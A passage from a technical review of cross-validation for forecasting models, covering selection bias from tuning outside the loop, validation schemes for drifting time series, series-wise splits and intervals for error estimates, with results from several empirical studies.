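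Tuning outside the loop gave a lower error than tuning inside it on all 13 datasets. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, with a median of 0.20, and was more than twice its standard error on 11 of the datasets. The largest gap was on breast cancer data, where the error was 26.3% with tuning outside and 27.5% with tuning inside. On thyroid data the errors were 3.7% and 4.3%, so tuning outside the loop understated the error by about half a percentage point, or an eighth.

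Cawley and Talbot trace these gaps to variance in the tuning score. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 64 samples and used a search program to adjust the hyperparameters step by step to lower the four-fold cross-validation score. The score kept falling on average as the search went on, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later adjustments fitted peculiarities of the 64 samples.

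More hyperparameters make it easier to overfit the selection score. Cawley and Talbot also compared the two-hyperparameter classifier with a version that has a separate scale for each input. The second version can reproduce the first by setting all the scales equal, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. On heart disease data with 13 inputs and 170 training samples, it had a better (lower) leave-one-out score than the simple version, 37.0 against 42.6, but a higher test error, 22.8% against 16.7%. The version with separate scales was significantly better on only one of the 13 datasets. A forecaster who gives each lag its own penalty takes a similar risk.

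### How the bias can reverse a ranking

Selection bias, like a leak in the inner loop, preserves the ranking of methods only if it is about the same for all of them. But the bias depends on the noise in the scores, their correlation and the number of settings, which all vary between methods. Suppose the flat score is 0.2 points too low for a method with a true error of 10.0% and 0.8 points too low for one with a true error of 10.3%. The scores are then 9.8% and 9.5%, so the worse method appears better.

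Cawley and Talbot made one classifier falsely appear best in this way by using a shortcut that was common in published comparisons. Researchers tuned a classifier on the first five training sets of a benchmark, took the median of each hyperparameter, and used those values for all 100 training sets. When Cawley and Talbot tuned three classifiers separately on every training set, the average ranks were nearly tied at 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. When only the kernel ridge classifier used the shortcut, its average rank improved to 1.23, the other two averaged 2.38 each, and the difference was statistically significant.

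Comparisons are still unfair when every method uses the shortcut of tuning outside the test loop, because it favors some methods more than others. On five of the 13 datasets, it raised the score of kernel ridge regression significantly more than that of a Gaussian process classifier, which is tuned by a different criterion. The shortcut also raised scores most where the tuning was worst. When Cawley and Talbot tuned kernel ridge regression with only a few random splits, an unbiased test showed that it performed poorly, but the shortcut hid this.

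Reusing test data explains only part of the shortcut's advantage. In a simulation with no overlap between tuning and test data, the shortcut still lowered the error, because the median of five noisy choices is usually better than a single choice. The reported error in that simulation was accurate for the median settings but too low for a user who tunes on a single dataset.

### The case for flat cross-validation

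Cawley also co-wrote the best-known argument against routine nesting. Wainer and Cawley accept that the flat score is too optimistic and ask whether this leads a practitioner to choose a worse algorithm. They split each of 115 real two-class datasets in half six times. Each time, they used both flat and nested cross-validation on one half to choose among 12 classification algorithms, then measured the accuracy of the chosen algorithms on the other half.

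The two procedures chose the same algorithm out of 12 in 62% of cases, against 8% expected by chance. With only the three algorithms that did best overall, they agreed in 71% of cases, against 33% by chance. Agreement was higher on the 32 datasets with at least 2,000 rows, at 71% for all 12 algorithms and 80% for the top three.

Where the choices differed, the difference in accuracy was usually too small to matter. Wainer and Cawley compared it with the error of the nested estimate, measured against accuracy on the other half of the data, and found it 0.4 percentage points smaller on average. This standard is easier to meet on small datasets, where the estimates are noisy, but it still seems reasonable for somebody who needs one good classifier and can't detect a difference smaller than the noise. Always using random forests, the best algorithm on average, lost more accuracy than this standard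 allowed, so the choice of algorithm still matters.

Wainer and Cawley limit their advice in two ways. They tested algorithms with at most three hyperparameters, so they are less confident about comparisons that include methods with many more, such as deep networks or the classifier with a separate scale for each input. They also exclude research that aims to show that one algorithm is better than another, and their own rankings support this exclusion.

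| Algorithm | Average rank, nested | Average rank, flat |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Support vector machine (radial kernel) | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Gradient boosting | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The flat scores reverse the order of the top three. Wainer and Cawley suspect that gradient boosting gained because it had one more hyperparameter than the other two, which gave the search more room to overfit. Cawley and Talbot warned about this distortion, so the two papers are compatible.

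### Radiomics and other recent work

Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, tested whether Wainer and Cawley's conclusion extends to radiomics, which predicts diagnoses and outcomes from many measurements computed from medical scans. He used 32 datasets, each with 114 to 969 patients and often many more measurements than patients. He split each dataset in half ten times, each time building a model on one half and testing it on the other. The search covered combinations of three feature selection methods, several numbers of features and four types of classifier. He did all feature selection inside the training folds, so the flat score was too high only because the search had picked the best of many combinations.

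| Procedure | Estimated AUC | AUC on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, five folds | 0.754 | 0.662 |
| Flat, five folds, repeated five times | 0.731 | 0.669 |
| Flat, ten folds | 0.763 | 0.662 |
| Flat, ten folds, repeated five times | 0.744 | 0.668 |
| Nested, five outer folds | 0.662 | 0.662 |
| Nested, ten outer folds | 0.667 | 0.662 |

The flat estimates were too high by 0.062 to 0.102, while the nested ones were within 0.007 of the true values. Five-fold flat cross-validation exaggerated the classifiers' advantage over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) by more than half. Repeating the flat procedure with new random splits removed less than half of the bias, by averaging out some of the noise in the scores.

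Demircioğlu reports a maximum bias of 0.128 for a final model that averages the ten models from the folds. That model did worse on the other half of the data, with an AUC of 0.635, which widened the gap. A forecaster would normally deploy a model refitted on all the training data, for which the maximum bias is 0.102.

Nested cross-validation took more computation and gave a better estimate of the model's accuracy, but it did not improve the model. The model from five-fold flat cross-validation and the one deployed after nested cross-validation both had an average AUC of 0.662 on the other half of the data, because ordinary cross-validation chose the final settings in both cases.

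Demircioğlu repeated the experiment on 110 of Wainer and Cawley's datasets and found a flat bias of only about 0.008. He attributes the difference partly to signal strength, since the average AUC was about 0.89 on those datasets and 0.66 on the radiomic ones. Bias was also larger on smaller radiomic datasets, but he found no significant link between bias and the number of features. The second experiment also left out feature selection, which shortened the list of candidates, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the data.

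*Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT* (2026) shows a more modest effect in a smaller medical example. Its system diagnoses a heart defect from scans and can use any of 15 combinations of components. The AUC was 0.829 on the original single split, 0.811 with repeated flat cross-validation, and 0.787 when an inner loop chose the combination and the decision threshold. The drop of 0.024 from flat to nested cross-validation is about the size of the variation between repeats. The inner loops chose 11 different combinations across 50 outer folds, so the data gave little reason to prefer any one of them. Two earlier design choices were made outside the loop, so even the nested figure may be somewhat optimistic.

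Evidence on regression is scarcer. Schneider and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Schröder and others, which covered 64 datasets, some with numerical targets. The gap between validation and test scores was smaller for regression and many-class problems than for two-class problems. Larger validation sets narrowed the gap, as did replacing a single holdout with ten-fold cross-validation. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to choose the next setting to try, widened the gap compared with random search but found slightly better models. Fabris and Freitas (2019), also summarised by Schneider and colleagues, found the gap mainly on datasets with 1,000 observations or fewer.

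### What carries over to forecasting

The company should also expect selection bias in forward validation, but the amounts above don't apply there, because they are measured in classification error or AUC and depend on the data and the list of candidates.

These experiments help to judge which forecasting problems are most at risk. The company's ten similar regressions have few hyperparameters, like Wainer and Cawley's algorithms, so a flat comparison would probably choose a setting about as good as the one a nested comparison would choose. The flat comparison's error estimate is less reliable, because the 60 test months are about as many observations as the smallest radiomic datasets had for training, and the losses in those months may be related to each other. If the company also screened hundreds of weather, price and web-search series as possible inputs, its problem would be much more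 like the radiomic ones, and the flat score could be badly wrong.

None of these experiments tests whether a nested score predicts error at a later date. The test samples were either fresh draws from the same simulation or a random part of the same dataset, so an "unbiased" score is unbiased only for more data of the same kind. Baygin and colleagues warn that nesting cannot correct for an unrepresentative sample or an outer split that puts related records in both the training and test sets. A demand series with shuffled months can have both problems. If shuffling the months lowered the apparent error by 10% and tuning on the test months lowered it by another 3%, nested cross-validation with shuffled folds would remove only the 3%.

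To isolate the effect of nesting in a time series, an experimenter would keep the same outer test blocks and training sets and change only the tuning. One version would tune once on the whole series, while the other would tune again before each test block. The experimenter would then compare both error estimates with the model's error in a later period that neither version had used.

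## Experiments on time series: which splits predict later error

Most researchers who experiment on time series have studied a different question, namely which way of splitting a series gives the error estimate closest to the model's later error. In these experiments, the researcher hides the end of each series, say months 97 to 120 of the demand series, and uses several splitting schemes to estimate the model's error from months 1 to 96. The researcher then refits the model on all 96 months, forecasts the hidden months, and compares each estimate with the error of those forecasts. If the squared error on the hidden months is 100, a shuffled cross-validation estimate of 90 misses by −10, and a forward validation estimate of 104 misses by +4.

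Researchers average over many series because the error measured on a single series is noisy. If forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of a mean squared error over 24 held-out months is about 29% of its expected value. The average signed difference between a scheme's estimate and the later error measures the scheme's bias, while the average absolute or squared difference combines bias and noise. Noise in the held-out months adds about the same amount to every scheme's squared difference, which makes the schemes look more alike than they are.

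### Simulated series that drift

Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, applied this design to simulated series whose underlying process changes slowly. For each type of change, he generated 1,000 series of 10,000 values and held out the last fifth of each. Each series followed an autoregression with one to five lags and randomly drawn coefficients. His models always used five lags, so they never omitted a relevant one. Bergmeir and colleagues defend ordinary cross-validation under this condition.

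He compared eight schemes, most with ten splits. Three were cross-validation schemes: shuffled, blocked, and blocked with a gap of five rows. Three were forward validation schemes: an expanding window, a sliding window, and one in which every model forecasts all the remaining data instead of only the next block. The last two tested once, on the final 10% or 30% of the available data. He measured error as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error divided by the variance of the values being forecast.

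When the process did not change, shuffled cross-validation came closest to the later error, apparently just because it tests on more rows. With linear regression, the average squared difference between the estimate and the later error is almost exactly 0.5 × (1/2,000 + 1/n), where 2,000 is the number of hidden values and n is the number of rows the scheme tests on.

| Scheme | Rows tested (n) | Squared miss (× 10,000) | Value from the formula |
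|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10% | 800 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Last 30% | 2,400 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Expanding window | 4,800 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Shuffled cross-validation | 8,000 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

By this formula, noise in the hidden values accounts for 2.5 of the 3.1 that remain for shuffled cross-validation, and no scheme could remove it. The size of the training sets hardly matters here, because even 3,200 rows are plenty for estimating six coefficients. It would matter more for a company with only 120 months of data.

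When the process changes, the ranking of the schemes depends on what changes. The next table again shows squared misses for linear regression, multiplied by 10,000.

| What changes over the series | Shuffled | Blocked | Expanding window | Last 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| Level wanders randomly | 230 | 97 | 93 | 98 |
| Coefficients fall by 10% | 19 | 17 | 9 | 12 |
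| Coefficients wander randomly | 261 | 224 | 158 | 94 |
| Coefficients rise and fall in cycles | 28 | 26 | 30 | 49 |
| Variance of the shocks falls by 99% | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 11 |

Forward validation predicts later error better than cross-validation when the process moves away from its past and doesn't return. Cross-validation does better when the coefficients are cyclical, because the held-out period then resembles some earlier part of the series. Even a huge fall in the variance of the shocks made little difference to the ranking, probably because the error is measured relative to the variance of the series.

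Schnaubelt varied how much the coefficients shrank over the whole series, from zero to 30%. Shuffled cross-validation deteriorated fastest, and it was clearly worse than forward validation once the coefficients had shrunk by about 6%. Above 18%, the single test on the last 10% of the series performed best. When the models predicted only whether the series would rise or fall, shuffled cross-validation became clearly worse than forward validation at about 15%.

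The paper's abstract states that cross-validation often has both the largest bias and the largest variance. The detailed results for linear regression support this claim better for bias than for variance. Across eight types of change, shuffled cross-validation had the largest bias in seven but the largest variance in only two, those in which the coefficients jumped or wandered randomly. In the other six, one of the single final blocks had the largest variance.

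### Why the estimates were too low

When the coefficients fell by 10%, every scheme underestimated the later error. The estimate from shuffled cross-validation was 3.2 percentage points too low, blocked cross-validation 3.0, the expanding window 1.8 and the last 10% 0.8. Schnaubelt explains that smaller coefficients leave less for a model to predict, so the series gets harder to forecast as it goes on.

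Each bias depends mostly on the age of the test rows. The hidden part is centred 90% of the way through the series, while the average test row lies at 40% for cross-validation, 56% for the expanding window and 76% for the last 10%. The biases are roughly proportional to the distances between these positions and the centre of the hidden part. Training on future data matters much less, since shuffling the rows instead of keeping them in blocks adds only 0.2 points. If the coefficients had grown instead, cross-validation would presumably have been too pessimistic.

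When the level of the series wandered, shuffled cross-validation underestimated later error by 9.6 points, blocked cross-validation by 2.5 and the expanding window by 0.8. This fits the interpolation argument from the theory, because a shuffled test row has training rows on both sides that reveal the level, while most rows in a long block do not. Part of the 9.6 points probably comes from the error measure, though, which divides by the variance of the test values. A shuffled fold contains every level the series has passed through, so its variance is larger and its score is lower even if the forecasts are no better.

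The 6% threshold applies to series of 10,000 values. In another experiment, Schnaubelt fixed the fall at 10% and varied the length from 250 to 50,000. Below about 2,000 values, cross-validation was the best scheme, especially in its blocked form, because noise and small training sets then did more harm than the drift. If the bias is proportional to the drift and the noise shrinks with the square root of the length, the break-even point for 120 months would be a fall of between 40% and 55%. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that a changing level of demand is a better reason for the company to test forwards than a modest weakening in the link between one month's demand and the next.

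Schnaubelt repeated the comparison on real data, the daily returns of S&P 500 companies from 1990 to 2015. The models predicted whether a stock would beat that day's median return. He drew 1,000 samples, each with 250 stocks and 1,000 usable trading days, and again hid the last fifth. With random forests, shuffled cross-validation understated the error rate by 0.89 percentage points, blocked cross-validation by 0.41 and the expanding window by 0.27. The forward scheme that forecasts all the remaining data understated it least, by 0.17. Models for this task are typically right only about 54% of the time, so a bias of 0.89 points is more than a fifth of their advantage over guessing.

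### Real series, in two versions

Simulations show the effect of a known drift, but not how much drift forecasters should expect. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* compares eleven schemes on real series, withholding the last 30% of each and forecasting one step ahead from lagged values. The 2019 preprint uses 62 series, half of which a statistical test classed as stationary. The 2020 journal version uses 174, of which 97 are stationary.

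Repeated holdout, one of the schemes, draws forecast origins at random, trains on a fixed share of the series just before each one, and tests on a shorter stretch just after it. With the study's settings, the demand company would pick ten random origins between months 72 and 108, train on the 72 months before each, and test on the 12 months after it. Repeated holdout is a kind of forward validation with a sliding window, except that the test periods can overlap.

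| Series | Preprint, 62 series | Journal version, 174 series |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Shuffled cross-validation best, then repeated holdout | Blocked cross-validation best, shuffled among the worst |
| Non-stationary | Single and repeated holdout best, shuffled among the worst | Repeated holdout best, then blocked cross-validation, shuffled worst |
| Direction of the errors | Cross-validation mostly too low, forward schemes mostly too high | Most schemes too high, shuffled cross-validation too low |

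In both versions, repeated holdout suits non-stationary series and shuffled cross-validation tends to be optimistic. The results differ for shuffled cross-validation on stationary series, which ranked best in the first version and among the worst in the journal version. Both versions used the same methods to choose the number of lags and test stationarity, so the change of series is the most likely cause. The ranking from 31 series was evidently too fragile to rely on. The journal version's result favoring blocks on stationary series rests on three times as many series and fits the theory, since real models rarely have perfectly uncorrelated errors.

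Both versions rely mainly on average ranks, which show how often a scheme came closer to the later error than its rivals but not by how much. The journal version also includes a statistical comparison that treats differences of less than 2.5% as ties, and repeated holdout still came out ahead on non-stationary series.

The study also reran earlier simulations by Bergmeir and others, with 1,000 stationary series of 200 values from each of three processes. Cross-validation again beat a single holdout on all three. But *Evaluating time series forecasting models* points out that this comparison is uneven, because it sets an average over many test folds against the result from one. Forward validation from several origins did much better than the single holdout on the series generated from three lags, and a version with a gap between training and test blocks was the best scheme there. Results on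 the other two processes were mixed. Part of the apparent weakness of testing forwards therefore comes from testing only once, which Tashman had argued against in 2000.

In the preprint, lengthening the simulated series from 100 to 3,000 values had no noticeable effect on the schemes' errors. These series were stationary, so they had no drift to become more important as the noise shrank. This may explain the apparent conflict with Schnaubelt's threshold of 2,000.

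### What a wrong choice costs

An inner loop needs a scheme that ranks models well, even if its error estimates are poor. Cerqueira and colleagues (2021) tested how well ten schemes do this on 3,111 real series, most of them daily series from the M4 forecasting competition. For each series, they used each scheme to choose among 50 models, which came from different settings of 11 learning algorithms. They then compared the chosen model's error on the held-out last 30% of the series with the error of the best of the 50 models.

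Each scheme picked the best model only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. But when it picked a different model, that model's error was usually only slightly higher. The table gives the median amount by which the chosen model's root mean squared error exceeded the best model's.

| Scheme | All series | Under 1,000 values | Over 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding window | 0.28% | 1.39% | 0.24% |
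| Blocked cross-validation | 0.29% | 1.34% | 0.25% |
| Shuffled cross-validation | 0.32% | 1.30% | 0.29% |
| Sliding window, one block of training data | 0.34% | 1.70% | 0.28% |
| Repeated holdout | 0.35% | 1.40% | 0.30% |
| Single holdout | 0.58% | 2.25% | 0.51% |

Only the single holdout clearly differs from the other schemes, and it does worse. This supports using several inner blocks when the company has only one series. Short series made the choice harder for every scheme, and the demand series is far shorter than any in the study, which required at least 500 values. The company should therefore expect a wrong choice to raise its error by more than 1.3%, though the study doesn't show how much more.

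Results also varied widely around the medians, and every scheme chose a much worse model on some series. The typical loss in accuracy may be small partly because many daily economic and financial series behave almost like random walks, for which most reasonable models give nearly the same forecast. The differences between good and bad models would probably be clearer for a product with strong seasonality.

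Repeated holdout, the best scheme for estimating error on non-stationary series, was only average at choosing models. Cerqueira and colleagues note that shuffled cross-validation gave the worst error estimates on the 174 series of the earlier study, but at choosing models it was only 0.04 percentage points behind the best scheme, and on short series it was slightly ahead of most others. Similarly, Wainer and Cawley found that for classifiers on independent data, flat tuning usually selected about as good an algorithm as nested tuning.

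The researchers also tried dropping the earliest 40% of the expanding-window folds, which have the shortest training sets. This should help if short training sets lead to poor model choices, as Li's theory predicts. On series under 1,000 values, the loss in accuracy stayed at 1.39% when the researchers averaged each model's errors across folds, but fell from 1.44% to 1.30% when they averaged its ranks. On longer series, dropping the folds increased the loss under both kinds of averaging. The gain for short series is small and inconsistent, but dropping the early folds saves computing time.

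### Splitting across series as well as time

The studies so far mostly fit a separate model to each series. Retailers and other companies with many products often train one model, called a global model, on the series for all their products, which makes another kind of split possible, by series. Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of split and use nested loops throughout, so their study is the closest of these experiments to the procedure in the worked example.

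The drawing shows both splits for three products. T marks test data, o marks training data, i marks past values that the model receives only as inputs when it forecasts, and - marks unused data.

```
             Time-wise split       Series-wise split
Product A    o o o o o o T T       o o o o o o - -
Product B    o o o o o o T T       o o o o o o - -
Product C    o o o o o o T T       i i i i i i T T
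```

In a time-wise split, the model trains on the past of every product and forecasts the future of the same products. In a series-wise split, it trains on the past of some products and forecasts the future of others. Both splits keep test dates after training dates, but the series-wise split also tests whether the model can forecast a product it was not trained on, such as one the company has just added.

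The researchers used 11 public datasets with 5,776 series in total, including tourism, hospital, electricity and traffic data, and ten types of neural network. They hid the last two forecast horizons of every series. For each type of network in each outer fold, they tried 20 random settings, scored them on the most recent part of the outer training series, retrained the network with the best setting, and measured its error on the outer test data. With five outer folds, this takes 10 × 5 × 21 = 1,050 fits per dataset. They ran everything three times with different random seeds.

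They compared the time-wise split with six series-wise ones. The holdout keeps 30% of the series for testing, and five-fold cross-validation tests each series once. Monte Carlo cross-validation trains on a random half of the series and tests on another 20%. The bootstrap draws training series with replacement and tests on the ones left out. The holdout and the bootstrap each have a repeated version that averages five random draws. The paper states how many folds it used only for series-wise schemes, so the time-wise split apparently had a single outer test block.

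The researchers measured error by the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), here the model's mean absolute error divided by that of a simple forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier. A MASE of 0.88 means the model's error is 12% lower than the simple forecast's. In the main experiment, they also withheld all data from 30% of the series until the final test, to imitate the arrival of new products. In a second experiment, all the series were available from the start.

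| Outer split | Gap, new series | Too low, new series | Rank, new series | Gap, same series | Too low, same series | Rank, same series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-wise | 0.109 | 32% | 4.9 | 0.092 | 31% | 3.5 |
| Holdout | 0.141 | 37% | 3.5 | 0.109 | 42% | 4.1 |
| Repeated holdout | 0.132 | 26% | 4.0 | 0.105 | 26% | 3.9 |
| Five-fold | 0.124 | 26% | 3.6 | 0.108 | 26% | 4.4 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.140 | 27% | 3.7 | 0.127 | 25% | 3.9 |
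| Bootstrap | 0.120 | 32% | 4.3 | 0.119 | 31% | 4.1 |
| Repeated bootstrap | 0.126 | 26% | 4.0 | 14.321 | 24% | 4.2 |

"Gap" is the average absolute difference between the estimated MASE and the later MASE, and "too low" is the share of cases where the estimate was below the later error. "Rank" is a split's place among the seven, based on the later accuracy of the network chosen with it, with 1 as the best.

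The time-wise split had the smallest gap in both experiments. With new series, it was off by 0.109 on average, or about an eighth of a typical MASE. It understated the error in 32% of cases, more often than most of the series-wise splits, though less often than the single series-wise holdout (37%). All the splits overstated the error more often than not, as one would expect when the models in the nested loops train on less data than the final one.

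The best split for choosing a network depended on whether new series appeared. With new series, the time-wise split had the worst average rank, and the networks it selected had an average MASE of 0.883, compared with 0.858 for the series-wise holdout. Without new series, the time-wise split had the best rank and the lowest average MASE, at 0.849. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that accurate error estimates do not guarantee accurate selection, and that a company should use series-wise splits if it expects new series and time-wise splits otherwise.

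The advice is sensible, because it makes the test resemble the planned use of the model, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks in the table. Schnaubelt checked differences in average rank with the Nemenyi test. With seven splits and 11 datasets, a difference must be about 2.7 ranks to be significant at the 5% level, and the largest difference here is 1.3. Treating the three seeds as separate datasets would lower the threshold only to about 1.6. The average MASE depends heavily on one dataset, a collection of 21 weather series on which the time-wise split's choices scored 1.115 and the holdout's 0.920. Without that dataset, the two averages are 0.859 and 0.852. The holdout also identified the best network more often, in 36% of cases against 27%, but with 11 datasets and three seeds that is 12 correct choices against nine.

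The 14.321 for the repeated bootstrap must be an anomaly. Every other gap in the table lies between 0.09 and 0.15, and the later errors average less than 1. The paper doesn't explain the figure. It may be a misprint, or a network may have failed to train properly in one of the folds. With 11 datasets, ten networks and three seeds, the average covers 330 estimates, so one estimate about 4,700 too high would be enough to produce it. Such a failure would barely affect selection, because it would only stop the failed network from being chosen, and the repeated bootstrap did choose about as well as the other series-wise splits. When averaging outer scores over a few folds, it is worth checking the separate scores as well.

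The study does not measure the optimism that comes from choosing the best of its ten network types by outer score. Its gaps are averages over all ten types, while a company would report the outer score of the winning network. The nested loops do not correct for this selection, because the inner loop chooses only the settings within each type.

### Flat against nested tuning

None of the experiments above compares flat with nested tuning. Schnaubelt and *Evaluating time series forecasting models* test models with mostly fixed settings, the 2021 study chooses models with a single layer of splits, and the 2026 study uses nested tuning for every scheme. Direct comparisons on time series are scarce. Two use yearly climate and crop data, but neither uses forward splits.

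In *Nested leave-two-out cross-validation for the optimal crop yield model selection*, Dinh and Aires (2022) predicted how far crop yields would depart from their long-term trend, using 19 years of data for coffee in one Vietnamese district and 22 years for maize in 96 French departments. For coffee, the candidate inputs were 38 monthly values of temperature and rainfall. Even if these were unrelated to yield and to each other, the best of them would typically have a correlation of about 0.5 with the 19 yields by chance.

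They used two methods to choose the number and type of inputs and to compare linear regression with neural networks. In ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation, they scored each candidate on the years left out and picked the best. In the nested version, they set aside one year for testing and another for validation, and repeated this for every ordered pair of years, much as Stone had done with his satellites. With 19 years, this takes 19 × 18 = 342 fits for each candidate. For both crops, leave-one-out led to models that were too complex, while the nested version led to simpler models that forecast yields better.

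Nesting therefore changed the choice of model here as well as the error estimate, unlike in most of the evidence from independent data, probably because of the very short series and long list of inputs. However, the test isn't a true forecast, because the models trained on years after the test year. Dinh and Aires also estimated the long-term trend before splitting the data, so information about later yields could enter the earlier values.

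*Seasonal prediction of Horn of Africa long rains using machine learning* (2022) compares two ways of selecting predictors. The study predicted rainfall in March, April and May from sea temperatures, winds, land conditions and climate indices, one to three months ahead, with data from 1981 to 2014. It used two forms of penalised regression, random forests and a small neural network. The researchers tuned these with nested cross-validation, using five outer folds and four inner folds, except that the neural network had a single validation set in the inner loop. In one version, they selected the predictors that correlated with rainfall over the whole period before cross-validation. In the other, they repeated this selection inside the cross-validation loop.

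The difference reversed the study's conclusion. The four statistical methods often beat the seasonal forecasts of a leading physical weather model when predictors were selected on all the years, but all four did worse than the physical model when the selection was done inside the loop. The study describes selecting predictors on the full record as common in seasonal forecasting, so other published results may have the same fault. Both versions nested the tuning of penalties and other hyperparameters, so the comparison measures only the effect of selecting predictors too early. That alone was enough to spoil the estimate, as in the experiments by Vabalas and colleagues.

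The temporalcv example changes more than the tuning, and a forward test that changes only the tuning appears to be missing from the literature.

A rough calculation has to take its place. If ten equally good settings have scores with a correlation of 0.9, as in the theory of selection bias, choosing the best one on the 4,800 test rows of Schnaubelt's expanding window makes its score about 1% too low. In his series with coefficients that fall by 10%, shuffled cross-validation understated the error by roughly 4% or 5%, so the choice of split matters more than nesting for such a long series. For the company's 60 test months, the earlier calculation gave about 9%, so nesting matters at least as much as the split.

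## How uncertain the error estimate is

Nested forward validation removes most of the bias from the company's error estimate, but the estimate can still be far from the true error. By the earlier calculation, the average of 60 independent squared losses has a standard deviation of 18% of the true error. If the true error is 100, a score of 80 or 120 would not be unusual. Removing a selection bias of 9% does not narrow that range.

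Analysts usually express this uncertainty as a standard error, an estimate from the data at hand of how much the score would vary between datasets. Suppose the five yearly test blocks have average losses of 60, 90, 105, 165 and 80. Their mean is 100 and their standard deviation is about 40. Dividing 40 by √5 gives a standard error of 18, and the textbook 95% interval runs from 65 to 135.

That interval would be too narrow even if the five scores were independent. With only five, the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate. If the scores are normally distributed, it has a 95% chance of falling between 35% and 167% of the true value. Using Student's t distribution corrects for this by replacing the multiplier of 1.96 with 2.78, which widens the interval to 51–149. This correction does not account for the training data that the five models share, or for the similarity of losses in neighbouring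 months.

### What one run cannot reveal

The effect of shared training data is best understood for independent rows and shuffled folds. Let v be the variance of one fold's average loss and c the covariance between the averages of two folds, both taken over many datasets. With K folds,

variance of the score = v/K + (1 − 1/K)c

expected estimate from the spread across folds = (v − c)/K

The variance estimate is too low by exactly c, the covariance between two fold averages. *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) also derives this bias. The covariance is usually positive because the models share most of their training rows. A few misleading rows make all the models worse, which raises all the fold scores together and leaves the spread between them unchanged. With five folds whose averages have a correlation of 0.2, the true variance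 is 2.25 times the estimated one, so the standard error should be 1.5 times as large.

*No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no formula based on one run of k-fold cross-validation, including one that estimates c and adds it back, gives the right variance on average for every distribution of data. The covariance describes how fold scores vary together from one dataset to the next, and a single run uses only one dataset. Simulations by Bengio and Grandvalet suggest that a larger dataset doesn't solve the problem, because c and the variance both shrink in inverse proportion to the number of rows, so the estimate stays too low by a similar percentage. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) lists several biased estimators that statisticians have tried instead.

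The theorem does not settle whether several runs could estimate the variance. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) estimates it by repeating the whole procedure at least twice with independent random seeds. Whether that helps a company depends on what changes between its runs. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) divide the variance into sampling variance, which comes from the data, and split noise, which comes from randomly assigning rows to folds. Reshuffling the same 108 rows reveals only the split noise. K-fold has hardly any split noise, because each run uses every row once for testing and k − 1 times for training. Ten reshuffled runs with nearly identical scores are therefore no evidence that another ten years of demand would give a similar score.

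Forward validation has no random splits, so all the variance in its error estimate is sampling variance. O'Connell and Speiser's exact formula doesn't apply to forward validation, even when rows are independent, because it requires a design that uses all rows in the same way. In the worked example, the earliest rows are used to train all five models and never to test them, while the last twelve are used only for testing.

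### Error of the fitted model

The company would like an interval for the error of the model it deploys, but cross-validation is better at estimating the average error of the fitting procedure. Bates and colleagues' proof for least squares shows why. The cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, which are what the fitted model leaves unexplained, while the model's true error depends only on its estimated coefficients. For given inputs, the coefficients and residuals are independent, so the score does not reflect whether the company was unlucky with its coefficients. A score from a different dataset with the same inputs would estimate this model's error just as well. In simulations of logistic regression and penalised models, Bates and colleagues found that the score does follow the fitted model's error, but only weakly.

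This distinction matters little for the demand series. By a rough calculation, the true error of a twelve-lag model fitted to 108 rows varies by about 4% around its average. Adding this variation to the noise in the score raises the standard deviation from 18% to about 19%. The distinction becomes important when a model has nearly as many inputs as rows.

Still other published intervals estimate the average error of the K models fitted during the run. O'Connell and Speiser give a 2020 method by Bayle and others as an example. An interval valid for those K models can be too narrow for the model the company finally uses.

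### An interval for independent data

Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 features, only four of which affected the outcome, and fitted a penalised logistic regression with a fixed penalty. The ordinary interval, which treats all 90 losses as independent, missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

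Their remedy is the other scheme called nested cross-validation, mentioned earlier, which involves no tuning. It compares cross-validation scores with the error on data that was not used to compute them.

1. Leave out one fold, run ordinary cross-validation on the rest, and record the score.
2. Fit a model to all the remaining folds and compute its average loss on the fold left out.
3. Square the difference between the two figures.
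4. Subtract the estimated variance of the average in step 2, which is the variance of the individual losses divided by their number.
5. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions of the data, then average the results.

Step 4 is needed because the left-out fold gives only a noisy measurement of the model's true error. If the score is 100 and the left-out fold averages 120, the squared difference is 400. If noise in the fold's average has a variance of 300, the remaining 100 is due to the score, which means a typical error of 10. A single repetition can easily give a negative number, so Bates and colleagues average over 200 random divisions. They also multiply the result by (K − 1)/K, since each score in step 1 comes from less data than the company has.

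The next table shows how often intervals missed the error of the fitted model in their simulations, where the target was again 10%.

| Model | Rows | Features | Ordinary interval misses | New interval misses | Width relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100 | 20 | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Penalised logistic regression | 90 | 1,000 | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Penalised logistic regression | 200 | 1,000 | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
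| Penalised linear regression | 50 | 500 | 22% | 12% | 1.27 |
| Penalised linear regression | 100 | 500 | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |

The ordinary interval can also fail in less extreme cases. For plain least squares with 20 features, it was unreliable on datasets with fewer than about 400 rows.

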